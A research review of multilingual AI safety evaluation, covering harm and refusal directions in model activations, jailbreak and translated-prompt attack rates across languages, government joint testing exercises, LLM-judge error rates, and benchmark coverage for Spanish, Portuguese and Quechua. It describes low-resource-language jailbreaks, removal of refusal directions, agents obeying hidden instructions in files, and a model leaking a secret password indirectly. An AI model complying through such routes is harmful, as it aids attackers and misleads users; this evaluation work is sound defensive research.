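A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer before it produces each word. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. This gives them a direction, and they can score any new request by how far its activations lie along it. If harmful requests reliably score higher than harmless ones, the model represents the difference, whether or not it refuses.

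Suppose a model has an internal score for how harmful a request is, and tends to refuse when the score is above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Swahili, harmful requests score about 4 and harmless ones about 1. A threshold of 2.5 would separate the harmful Swahili requests from the harmless ones almost perfectly, so the model does represent the harm. But none of the Swahili requests reaches 5, so the model tends to answer even the harmful ones.

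In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found this pattern in some languages and a more basic failure in others. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B on 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of the same form, in English and 17 other languages. They sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available, with Spanish in the top tier and Guarani in the bottom one.

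For plain translated requests, Llama's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to more than 70% in the lower two. The highest figures, such as 100% in Yoruba, probably overstate the danger, because Ifebi and colleagues counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. They first removed only very short replies, garbled characters and text in the wrong language, so a fluent but irrelevant answer in Yoruba would count as unsafe.

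In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations, even where the models often complied with the harmful ones. In the bottom tier, the distinction in the activations was weaker. The classifier's accuracy was close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the later layers, and harmful and harmless requests in Guarani barely formed separate groups in any layer.

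A classifier trained separately for each language might pick up information that the model never uses. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran a stronger test. They used ten high-resource languages, including Spanish, to find a single direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, then applied it to 13 other languages. Across three open models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in the high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in all six, but harmful requests scored lower on it than in the high-resource languages.

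They then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to set a new cut-off for that language, and strengthened the harm signal in any request above it. Refusal of harmful requests rose to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. The method could only have been this selective if the activations contained information about harm.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma 2 9B, 94% were harmful requests that the new cut-off missed. In Qwen2.5 7B, 68% were requests that the method flagged and strengthened but that the model answered anyway.

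These results don't rule out weak comprehension. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, the same three models scored between 23% and 35%, where guessing would give about 25%. A model that understands so little Amharic may be reacting to a few recognisable words, such as the name of a weapon. Those words would be enough to separate most harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal might be too weak to trigger a refusal.

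A weak signal could also explain why responses in the Stanford data were less consistent in low-resource languages. If a request scores close to the model's cut-off for refusing, a little randomness can determine whether it does.

### Whether languages share a refusal mechanism

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found strong evidence that models use a shared refusal mechanism across languages. If each language had a separate mechanism, English tests would reveal little about the others. The researchers tested open models on 572 harmful requests in 14 languages, including Spanish. Removing the refusal direction they had found in English from a model's activations made it comply much more often in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had a similar effect. Adding the English direction instead reduced Gemma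 2 9B's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that some languages are still less safe because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. Llama 3.1 8B separated the two more clearly in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The account based on the strength of the signal does fit these figures, because harmful and harmless requests can be far apart and still both fall below the cut-off.

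Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They measured how far harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili move a model's activations along the English refusal direction, as a percentage of how far harmful requests in English move them. The figure was under 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%, and in several cases it was negative.

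The two findings are mostly compatible. Wang and colleagues showed that the English mechanism can control refusal in other languages, while Oppong and colleagues showed that harmful requests in four African languages rarely activate it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found both in one model, Qwen2.5 14B. Adding the English direction cut the model's compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. But the direction computed from Tajik requests had little effect on refusal in Tajik or Bashkir, and affected refusal in English much less than the English direction did.

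A larger model shows a similar split between detecting harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examined Sarvam-30B, an Indian model, in English and five Indian languages. In the middle layers, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. By the last layer, the parts of the network most closely associated with harm barely overlapped between English and the Indian languages. The model therefore seems to detect harm similarly in all six languages but to turn that detection into a refusal differently. Some of this may be specific to Sarvam, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

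Two studies disagree about Swahili and Amharic. Oppong and colleagues found that translated harmful requests in both languages moved Qwen2.5's activations slightly away from the English direction. Aziz and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless requests in both languages using a direction from high-resource languages. The two teams used different prompts, layers and directions, any of which might explain the conflict. The evidence from Aziz and colleagues is stronger because they changed the activations and saw refusals change. Oppong and colleagues only compared averages, and they acknowledge that their models split Amharic text into many small fragments, which may distort the measurements.

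Oppong and colleagues' data are also relevant to cultural mismatch. They had native speakers write a localised version of each translated prompt, and the two versions affected the activations in almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.95 or more). In Llama, the figure for Swahili was 27.3% for translated prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. Most of the signal had already disappeared when the prompts were translated, before native speakers localised them.

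Aziz and colleagues got a similar result with prompts that cover Indonesian harms in five language varieties. The three models refused only 6% to 16% of the prompts, but the method that read the models' activations missed about 5%. The harmless prompts came from a different collection, so the method may have reacted partly to differences in style. Still, it's hard to argue that the models answered because the harms were too foreign for them to represent.

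### Why the Grok results conflict

Grok appears least safe in English in the Stanford study, but XL-SafetyBench suggests it is far less safe in Spain than in the United States.

| | Stanford study | XL-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| **Versions** | Four versions of Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.20 |
| **Prompts** | The same plain requests, translated | Different jailbreak prompts for each country |
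| **Unsafe in English** | 22.0% | 3.1% |
| **Unsafe elsewhere** | 12.3% in Bengali, the lowest of the ten languages | 48.2% in Spain |
| **Partial or indirect help** | Safe if too general to act on | Unsafe |

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different versions of Grok and the Stanford study didn't include Spanish. In the Stanford data, the versions of Grok that reason before answering gave unsafe answers to 10.0% of the English prompts, compared with 35.4% for the versions that don't. That gap is larger than the one between English and any other language. Both kinds gave unsafe answers more often in English than in Bengali.

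Failure to understand the language doesn't explain why the older versions did better outside English. When Zhang and colleagues removed replies in which Grok failed to understand the language, along with requests that xAI's servers blocked, no rate in the four languages they checked rose by more than 0.75 points. Grading doesn't explain the reversal either. Both studies used GPT-5.2 as the judge, and Choi and colleagues applied their stricter rules to both Spain and the United States.

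The strangest result is that Grok 4.20 failed on only 3.1% of prompts in the United States test. Every prompt was a jailbreak that had worked on another model, and older versions of Grok failed far more often on plain requests in English. xAI may have trained the newer version to recognise jailbreaks using mostly English examples, which would lower the American rate and leave the Spanish one high. This would also fit the result for Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted one published jailbreak every time in English but not in Spanish. Neither study tested this explanation, and the Spanish prompts may simply have been harder.

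An evaluator could settle the question by running one version of Grok on both the American and the Spanish prompts, each in both languages.

### Which causes apply to Spanish

Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain why safety behaviour changes in Spanish. Leading models do almost as well on knowledge tests in Spanish as in English. Ifebi and colleagues found that small open models clearly separate harmful from harmless requests in the top tier of languages, which includes Spanish. The shared refusal mechanism also works in Spanish. The evidence of a weak or missing harm signal comes from languages with much less training data.

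For plain requests, the gap between English and Spanish in these open models is small enough to depend on the grader. Wang et al. and Aziz et al. tested the same three models on the same collection of translated requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

| Model | Wang: English | Wang: Spanish | Aziz: English | Aziz: Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 2.4% | 7.3% | 12.1% |
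| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

In one study, every model did four or five points worse in Spanish. In the other, the drop was at most about two points, and Qwen did slightly better in Spanish. Wang and colleagues translated the answers back into English and graded them with WildGuard, whereas Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. Both studies found much larger gaps for Yoruba. Even Gemma, the safest of the three models, failed to refuse at least a third of the requests in that language.

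English-centred safety training is the most plausible cause of the failures that do appear in Spanish, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. A multilingual training experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues suggests that extra training can help. To show that a lack of Spanish training causes the failures, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of Spanish safety data.

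Bad translation distorts individual test items, though the confirmed examples are in Chinese and Bengali. Spanish has clearer evidence for cultural mismatch, but that evidence concerns failures to notice local rules, not failures to refuse harmful requests. Models often missed the Spanish customs and laws in Choi and colleagues' everyday scenarios, and translating the scenarios into English didn't help.

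These distinctions matter in Peru, where a public chatbot may have to work in Spanish and Quechua. If it fails in Spanish, the agency should first suspect the safety training or the test. A failure in Quechua might instead mean that the model doesn't represent the harm at all, as seems to happen in Guarani, and extra refusal training might then do little until the model understands the language better. None of these experiments included Quechua or Aymara, but an agency with an open model could check whether it represents the harm by using Aziz and colleagues' method, which needed only 64 labelled examples per language to set the cut-off and a few hundred more to test it.

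## Joint tests by government institutes and the reliability of automated graders

Most published safety rates for Spanish and other languages come from LLM judges. A judge that is less accurate in one language than in another can create a false gap between the two languages' safety rates or hide a real one. The best public evidence on this problem comes from two joint exercises by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which native speakers graded the same responses as the judges.

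### The exercise in ten languages

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders of the multilingual exercise and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. The testing took place in the months up to February 2025.

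Vij and colleagues give the full results. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams produced more than 6,000 translated prompts across the five categories of harm, including privacy and jailbreaks. A third model graded the responses, and then native speakers graded them too.

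Graders marked a response acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. When the automated judge and the human grader disagreed, the human's label counted. Acceptability averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language came within about 10–15% of English. Jailbreaks were the weakest category. For at least one of the models, only about half the responses to jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. The Korean team found 127 jailbreak prompts where the English and Korean responses really differed, and 98 of those attacks worked only in Korean. On privacy, though, English scored lower than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

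French is the closest of the ten languages to Spanish. Both models' average scores in French and English differed by about one point. But they scored 8 to 10 points higher in English on jailbreaks, and 6 to 8 points higher in French on a set of 36 prompts about private information, a difference of only two or three answers. The jailbreak gap deserves more weight because it is based on 251 prompts.

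The Cantonese results show that a grader's country can matter as much as the language. The annotator applied Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test copyright protection was harmless. Graders in Madrid and Lima could likewise disagree about a Spanish answer because their countries' laws differ.

### Where the judge and the native speakers disagreed

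Judge and human labels differed most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, the figure was 5% or less. Japanese has far more digital text than Kiswahili, so a language's share of training data is a poor predictor of how well a judge grades responses in it.

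These percentages are rough. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language in which the teams tested them, but the Farsi and Cantonese tests left them out, so those two languages had an easier mix. The French team reports that the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time and disagreed mainly about whether a response counted as a refusal. The 8.3% for French probably includes disagreements about refusals, which don't affect the unsafe rate. The human graders could also see the judge's labels, which may have swayed them towards agreeing.

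The Japanese team published the most useful breakdown. It covers 400 responses from each model to prompts without jailbreaks.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable responses the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable responses the judge wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |

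The automated judge ranked the models correctly but missed at least half of the unacceptable responses from each. An evaluation using only this judge would have reported model 1 as about twice as safe in Japanese as the native speakers found it.

Across languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but that the password wasn't "Delta012", and the judge passed the response. In Farsi, the models tended to explain themselves before refusing, and the judge often missed a refusal that didn't come at the start of the response.

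Human graders are also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another on many responses, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Farsi and Telugu had only one annotator each. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote, so the human graders could account for less than a fifth.

### How grading errors create a false gap

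A judge can make two kinds of error, and they push the reported rate in opposite directions. Missing an unsafe response lowers the rate, and flagging a safe one raises it:

Reported rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses in English and 100 of them are unsafe, a true rate of 10%. The judge misses 20% of the unsafe responses, so it catches 80. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 safe ones, which adds 45. The evaluator reports 125 unsafe responses, or 12.5%.

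Now suppose the model is exactly as safe in two other languages, but the judge's error rates are different.

| | Miss rate | False-flag rate | True unsafe rate | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Second language, lenient judge | 50% | 0% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Third language, strict judge | 20% | 15% | 10% | 21.5% |

The model would appear more than twice as safe in the second language as in English, and far less safe in the third. The second row is plausible because the judge performed roughly that way in Japanese.

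False flags matter most for the safest models. If the true rate in English were 1%, this judge would report 5.75%, and 4.95 points of that would be false flags. A difference of a few points between two very safe models, or between two languages for one such model, could easily come from the judge's errors.

An evaluator who knows both error rates in a language can work backwards to the true rate:

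True rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-flag rate)

For English this gives (12.5% − 5%) ÷ 75%, or 10%. The miss rate is hard to measure because a random sample of 100 responses would contain only about ten unsafe ones. If the judge missed two of those ten, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

It would be more efficient to have people check all 125 responses that the judge flagged and a random 200 of the 875 that it passed, which takes 325 human gradings instead of 1,000. In this example, they would confirm 80 of the flagged responses as unsafe. If they also found five unsafe responses among the 200, the estimate for the whole set would be about 102, or 10.2%, with a plausible range of roughly 9% to 13%. The evaluator would have to repeat this check in every language. The Network's 2026 guidance suggests a more formal method, prediction-powered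 inference, which uses a smaller set of human labels to correct the judge's labels on the full set.

### The exercise on agents

The Network's next exercise tested agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, files and payment systems. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the results to July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Agent A was a large closed model and agent B a smaller open one. Of the two judges, C was also large and closed, while D was smaller and officially supported only English.

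In 93 of the tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused outright. In another 38 the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction from an attacker. The last 25 were harmless requests that were vague or easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a set of messages when one of them contained a password. An agent generally failed a task if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get its tools to work on one, so a low pass rate can reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behavior.

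The table gives the share of tasks that each agent passed according to native speakers, and how often each judge disagreed with them. Where there are two disagreement figures, the first is for fraud and the second for leaks.

| Language | Agent A passed | Agent B passed | Judge C disagreed | Judge D disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% | 12% / 20% | 16% / 34% |
| French | 51% | 35% | 10% / 20% | 14% / 34% |
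| Japanese | about 52% | about 25% | – | – |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 30% / 45% | 38% / 45% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 27% / 25% | 44% / 52% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% | 22% overall | 27% overall |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | 9% / 25% | 16% / 28% |
| Mandarin | about 39% | about 27% | 34% / 52% | 45% / 65% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% | 35–40% overall | 35–40% overall |

The Japanese and Mandarin pass rates are weighted averages of the teams' results for each kind of task, and the Telugu rates are calculated from the reported drop from English. Some disagreement rates for Hindi and Mandarin are higher than the overall maximums that Seah and colleagues give (36% for judge C and 41% for judge D). The Mandarin team may have counted responses that people could not grade, which the overall figures leave out.

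Agent A did best in English and agent B in French. With 156 tasks, chance can move a rate near 50% by about eight points either way. Agent A's lead in English over French could therefore be noise, but its lead over Telugu is too large to be explained that way. On fraud tasks in Telugu, agent A carried out only part of the harmful request in 36% of cases, compared with 14% in English, often because a tool failed. The Canadian team saw the same pattern in Farsi and expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at using it.

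Both judges were much less reliable here than the judge of single answers had been. They had to follow a sequence of actions, and sometimes passed an agent that had started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. They were more lenient than human graders in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so no single correction would work for every language.

The Japanese team's figures include two cases in which a judge distorted the gap between languages. These are pass rates, so higher is safer.

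| | English, people | Japanese, people | English, judge | Japanese, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B, harmful requests | 33% | 27% | 53% | 33% |
| Agent A, hidden instructions | 66% | 58% | 26% | 29% |

In the first case, native speakers found a 6-point gap between English and Japanese, while the automated judge's scores showed a 19-point gap. In the second, people rated the agent safer in English, but the judge rated it slightly safer in Japanese. The second case covers only 38 tasks, so this reversal might disappear with more tasks, but the judge's 40-point error in English is too large to be explained by chance.

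### No joint exercise in Spanish or Portuguese

Neither exercise included Spanish or Portuguese, and there seems to have been no later one that did. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes another joint test, run by Singapore and South Korea, but it was about data leaks in 12 workplace tasks, not differences between languages. The Network met in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's account of the meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), says that members will next agree on further best practices, particularly for agents, and doesn't mention another multilingual exercise.

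The Network's lack of a Latin American member doesn't fully explain the omission. The choice of languages depended heavily on who worked at the institutes. Canada contributed Farsi and Telugu, and Singapore contributed Hindi, although none is an official language of the country that tested it. The European Union and the United States are members and could presumably find Spanish speakers. Grading answers against Peruvian law would be harder, because the graders would need to know that law.

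### What kappa measures

Studies usually summarise a judge's reliability with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two graders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most responses are safe. If 10% of responses were unsafe, a judge that labelled everything safe would agree with people 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

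For model 1 in the Japanese breakdown, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability for 360 of 400 responses, or 90%. The annotators marked 20.3% of the responses unacceptable and the judge marked 10.3%. If both had labelled responses at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 74% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.62. For model 2 they agreed on 95% of responses, but kappa was only about 0.52 because the judge missed a larger share of the few unacceptable responses.

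Choi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.66 for the jailbreak responses in XL-SafetyBench, with 82.9% agreement. Zhang and colleagues' Stanford study reports 0.80 to 0.83. Both used the same judge, so the difference must come largely from what it graded and how. XL-SafetyBench counts partial or indirect help as unsafe, and such help is harder to recognise than a direct answer to a plain request.

Kappa also changes with the share of unsafe responses, even if the judge's miss and false-flag rates stay the same. The judge in the worked example, which misses 20% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, has a kappa of 0.75 when half the responses are unsafe, 0.68 when a tenth are, and 0.36 when one in fifty is. Two studies can therefore report quite different kappas for equally accurate judges. Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict either, so readers can't use it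 to correct a reported rate. Miss rates and false-flag rates are more useful, and studies with human labels can easily publish them.

### Why pooled agreement can hide a weak language

Choi and colleagues checked 100 jailbreak responses from each of seven countries, including Spain, and found a kappa of 0.66 across all 700. The overall agreement of 82.9% is consistent with, hypothetically, 86% agreement in six countries and 64% in the seventh. If about half the responses in each country were unsafe, kappa would then be 0.72 in the six and 0.28 in the seventh. A Spanish regulator should therefore look for the result for Spain alone. Choi and colleagues give more detailed agreement statistics in an appendix.

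Pooling can also produce a high kappa for a judge that can't distinguish safe from unsafe responses within any language. Suppose 90 of 100 responses in one language are unsafe, and 10 of 100 in another. A judge that labels everything in the first language unsafe and everything in the second safe would match the human labels on 180 of the 200 responses. Its pooled kappa would be 0.80, about the same as in the Stanford study, but its kappa within each language would be 0. A real judge is unlikely to be this crude, but the rates in XL-SafetyBench vary a lot by country and model, and some of the pooled agreement may come just from the judge labeling responses unsafe more often in groups where most of them are.

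### Using the joint tests in an importing country

The joint exercises are most valuable for their native speakers, who check the prompts as well as the scores. In Malay, for instance, the translation of a request to "forge" someone's handwriting used the ordinary word for "copy", which made it sound innocent. A judge that saw only the Malay text would have had no reason to object. The shared method is also useful because the prompts for the multilingual exercise are public, as is Moonshot, the open-source software that Singapore used to run them. An agency in Lima could translate the prompts into Peruvian Spanish and follow the same grading criteria, though it would need to replace the Japanese names and institutions in some of them.

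Singapore and South Korea have since improved the grading. Baek and colleagues gave their judges between 5 and 15 yes-or-no questions per task and made them as factual as possible, asking whether an email disclosed any API keys (passwords for software) instead of whether it disclosed "sensitive information". They also recorded how often an agent failed before it reached the risky step, so that incompetence wouldn't count as safety. Both changes would be easy to copy in Spanish.

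The results are much less useful to a buyer. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the multilingual exercise but not which scores belong to which, and Seah and colleagues don't name their agents at all. One model did far worse than the other in Kiswahili, by up to 31 points in some categories, but a ministry reading this wouldn't know which to avoid. Withholding this information seems to conflict with a 2026 post by Canada's institute, which, according to UK AISI, argues for maximum transparency and would hold back only sensitive details such as jailbreak insights. Model names don't seem to be that sensitive. Both models in the multilingual exercise also date from 2024, so even the full scores would be a weak guide to a chatbot on sale in December 2026.

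The exercises have no legal force, so developers didn't have to fix anything and members didn't have to require tests in their own languages. So far, the exercises have mainly influenced practice. For example, the Frontier Model Forum cites the Singapore-led tests in its advice to developers on multilingual evaluation. The Network's guidance is also voluntary and mostly concerns tests of what models can do. It excludes refusal testing and has no specific advice on comparing languages, including on measuring an automated grader's errors separately in each one.

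## Which languages and legal systems the benchmarks cover

The joint government exercises left out Spanish and Portuguese. Academic researchers have published safety tests in both languages, but the largest Spanish-language test sets aren't specific to any one country, and very few tests in Spanish cover national law.

### Counting papers and scoring benchmarks

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues searched for "safe" or "safety" in abstracts from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main academic society for language technology. They found nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, removed the 28% that weren't about language model safety, and recorded which languages the rest studied.

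| Year | English only | Another language, or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |
| **Total** | **169** | **49** | **78%** |

The gap grew from 5 papers to 83, and Yong and colleagues conclude that the imbalance is getting worse. But the English-only share of papers shows no clear trend. It is 78% overall, well below the "over 90%" that Choi and colleagues attribute to what is almost certainly the same survey. Even 78% may be too high, because papers on hate speech or stereotypes in other languages don't always use the word "safety" in the abstract, so the survey may have missed some.

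Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. Spanish appeared mainly in papers that covered many languages at once, and averages from such papers can hide large differences between languages. On the translated XSafety prompts, the early open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 for harmlessness, but scored 88.8 in Spanish and 18.4 in Bengali.

Mustafa and Wu gave 37 benchmarks a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine dimensions, including whether the data came from native speakers, whether the harm categories were local, and whether the test covered dialects. Ten were capability benchmarks, which measure what a model knows or can do, so two dimensions specific to safety didn't apply to them. The highest total was 14 out of a possible 18.

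The 27 safety benchmarks scored lowest on dialects and mixed languages, averaging 0.44 out of 2. This is a problem for Spanish because people in Lima and Buenos Aires don't write to a chatbot in the same Spanish. Mustafa and Wu cite an Indonesian study in which models that seemed safe with formal prompts responded to colloquial ones with unsafe answers much more often.

Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 capability benchmarks. Researchers evidently know how to collect data in these languages but have mostly used it to test knowledge and skills.

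The scores are rough. Mustafa scored every benchmark, and Wu rescored 12 using summaries of the papers, without seeing Mustafa's scores. They gave the same score 51% of the time. They were within one point 92% of the time, but on a scale from 0 to 2, they could differ by more only if one gave a 0 and the other a 2. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.43.

Agreement was even lower on native data, with a kappa of 0.21. Mustafa and Wu describe eight benchmarks as fully native-authored, the same number that got the top score on that dimension, so another reader could easily reach a different count. They later tightened the definitions and updated the scores but didn't report a new agreement figure.

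*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 records through keyword filters, screening by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and manual checks. It finds a growing number of safety benchmarks for South and Southeast Asian languages but few for African ones.

The review's search terms included four African languages but no indigenous language of the Americas, and it covered only studies published in English. The absence of Quechua from the review is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tested models in that language. The review also repeats the 79% success rate for attacks on GPT-4 in low-resource languages without explaining that this figure pools attempts in several languages.

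### Scarcity of data, evaluations and institutions

The term "low-resource" can obscure which resources a language lacks. The table uses Mustafa and Wu's distinction between a lack of data, a lack of evaluations designed for the language, and a lack of institutions that can pay for such evaluations and find people to write and check them.

| Language | Data | Safety evaluations | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
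| Spanish | Plentiful | Large general sets, but few about a particular country | Research groups in several countries; no Latin American member of the International Network |
| Portuguese | Plentiful | A large Brazilian set on hateful text, but little for other countries | Active universities and companies in Brazil |
| Quechua | Very scarce | No known safety benchmark | Small projects on translation and language understanding |
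| Swahili | Scarce | Translated sets and two joint government exercises | Kenya is in the International Network; African researchers collaborate across borders |

Both joint government exercises included Swahili but not Spanish, although Spanish has far more digital text. A Latin American institute with a budget for testing might get Spanish included, but more Spanish training data would not.

Quechua lacks all three. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) lists several donated data sets that include Quechua, covering translation, question answering and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers hadn't yet used these sets to score models, and none of the sets tests safety. Quechua is also a family of languages and dialects, so a test written in Cusco Quechua might not suit speakers in Ancash.

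### What exists for Spanish and Portuguese

La Leaderboard is a public ranking of models in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Of its 66 data sets, 22 are in Spanish, including varieties from Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Only three of the 22 clearly concern safety: one on stereotypes, one on offensive language and one on fake news. The last two are classification tasks, so they measure whether a model recognises offensive language or fake news rather than whether it would write them.

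The larger safety datasets are mostly translations. M-ALERT has about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages, including Spanish, and XSafety has about 2,800 in each of ten. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has 45,000 items in 12 languages, but none in Spanish, Portuguese, Quechua or Swahili.

*BabelSafe* (2026) takes its harm categories from 17 regional regulatory sources, which should make it more useful for checking compliance with local rules. It has 51,000 items in 13 language settings. French has separate settings for general use and for Canada, but Spanish has only one for about twenty countries, and Portuguese has one for both Brazil and Portugal.

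The table shows what is available in Spanish for each type of harm.

| Type of harm | Spanish tests | Country or source of content |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | M-ALERT, XSafety, translated HarmBench | Mainly English originals |
| Jailbreaks | XL-SafetyBench; the scenarios in Mexican Spanish | Spain; English originals translated for Mexico |
| Stereotypes | SESGO; LACES (associations only) | Latin America, with many Colombian details; 15 Latin American countries |
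| Fraud and political misinformation | LatAm-RT; XL-SafetyBench | Latin America; Spain |
| Breaking a local law or custom by accident | XL-SafetyBench | Spain |
| Wrong advice on claiming a public benefit | No known benchmark | – |

Measured by number of prompts, Spanish has a safety benchmark at least as large as Brazil's MiJaBench, although some people working on AI safety in Latin America claim it has none. MiJaBench has 17,980 prompts in Portuguese. PolygloToxicityPrompts, which Lemofouet and colleagues include in their review, has 425,000 prompts in Spanish and 16 other languages, an average of 25,000 per language. Its prompts are naturally occurring text that might lead a model to write something toxic.

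No known set of Spanish jailbreak prompts based on local material is nearly as large as MiJaBench. XL-SafetyBench and LatAm-RT have only a few hundred prompts each for Spain and Latin America. SESGO has a few thousand prompts, but they are questions about stereotypes rather than jailbreaks.

The number of prompts in a benchmark is a poor measure of its coverage. MiJaBench covers only hateful text, so a Brazilian agency would still need other tests for fraud, self-harm and election misinformation.

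### Tests of national law

Brazil has the most developed tests of national law, partly because its professional exams come with public questions and official marking guides. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) introduces OAB-Bench, a set of 105 questions across seven areas of law, taken from the written part of three bar exams held in 2024. Human candidates need 6 points out of 10 to pass. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models tested, averaged 7.93 and passed all 21 papers.

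A harder benchmark, *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), tests 23 models on 74 questions from eight exams for aspiring judges. Sixteen of the questions require a complete civil or criminal judgment.

Spanish-speaking Latin America had no dedicated legal question-answering benchmark until recently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found six Latin American legal benchmarks among 41, and all six were Brazilian. Manrique and colleagues wrote 1,042 questions on Colombian law and used them to test 15 models without internet access. Spain has SpaLawEx, a legal test on La Leaderboard. Peru seems to have no equivalent.

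The table includes newer Brazilian results from the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* by Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026). Their employer, Maritaca AI, develops the Sabiá models and helped create both Brazilian exam benchmarks.

| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian bar exam, written answers (OAB-Bench) | 9.05 out of 10 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Brazilian judges' exams (Magis-Bench) | 6.97 to 7.79 out of 10 | Gemini 3 Pro |
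| Brazilian federal laws, multiple choice | 97.4% | Sabiá-4 |
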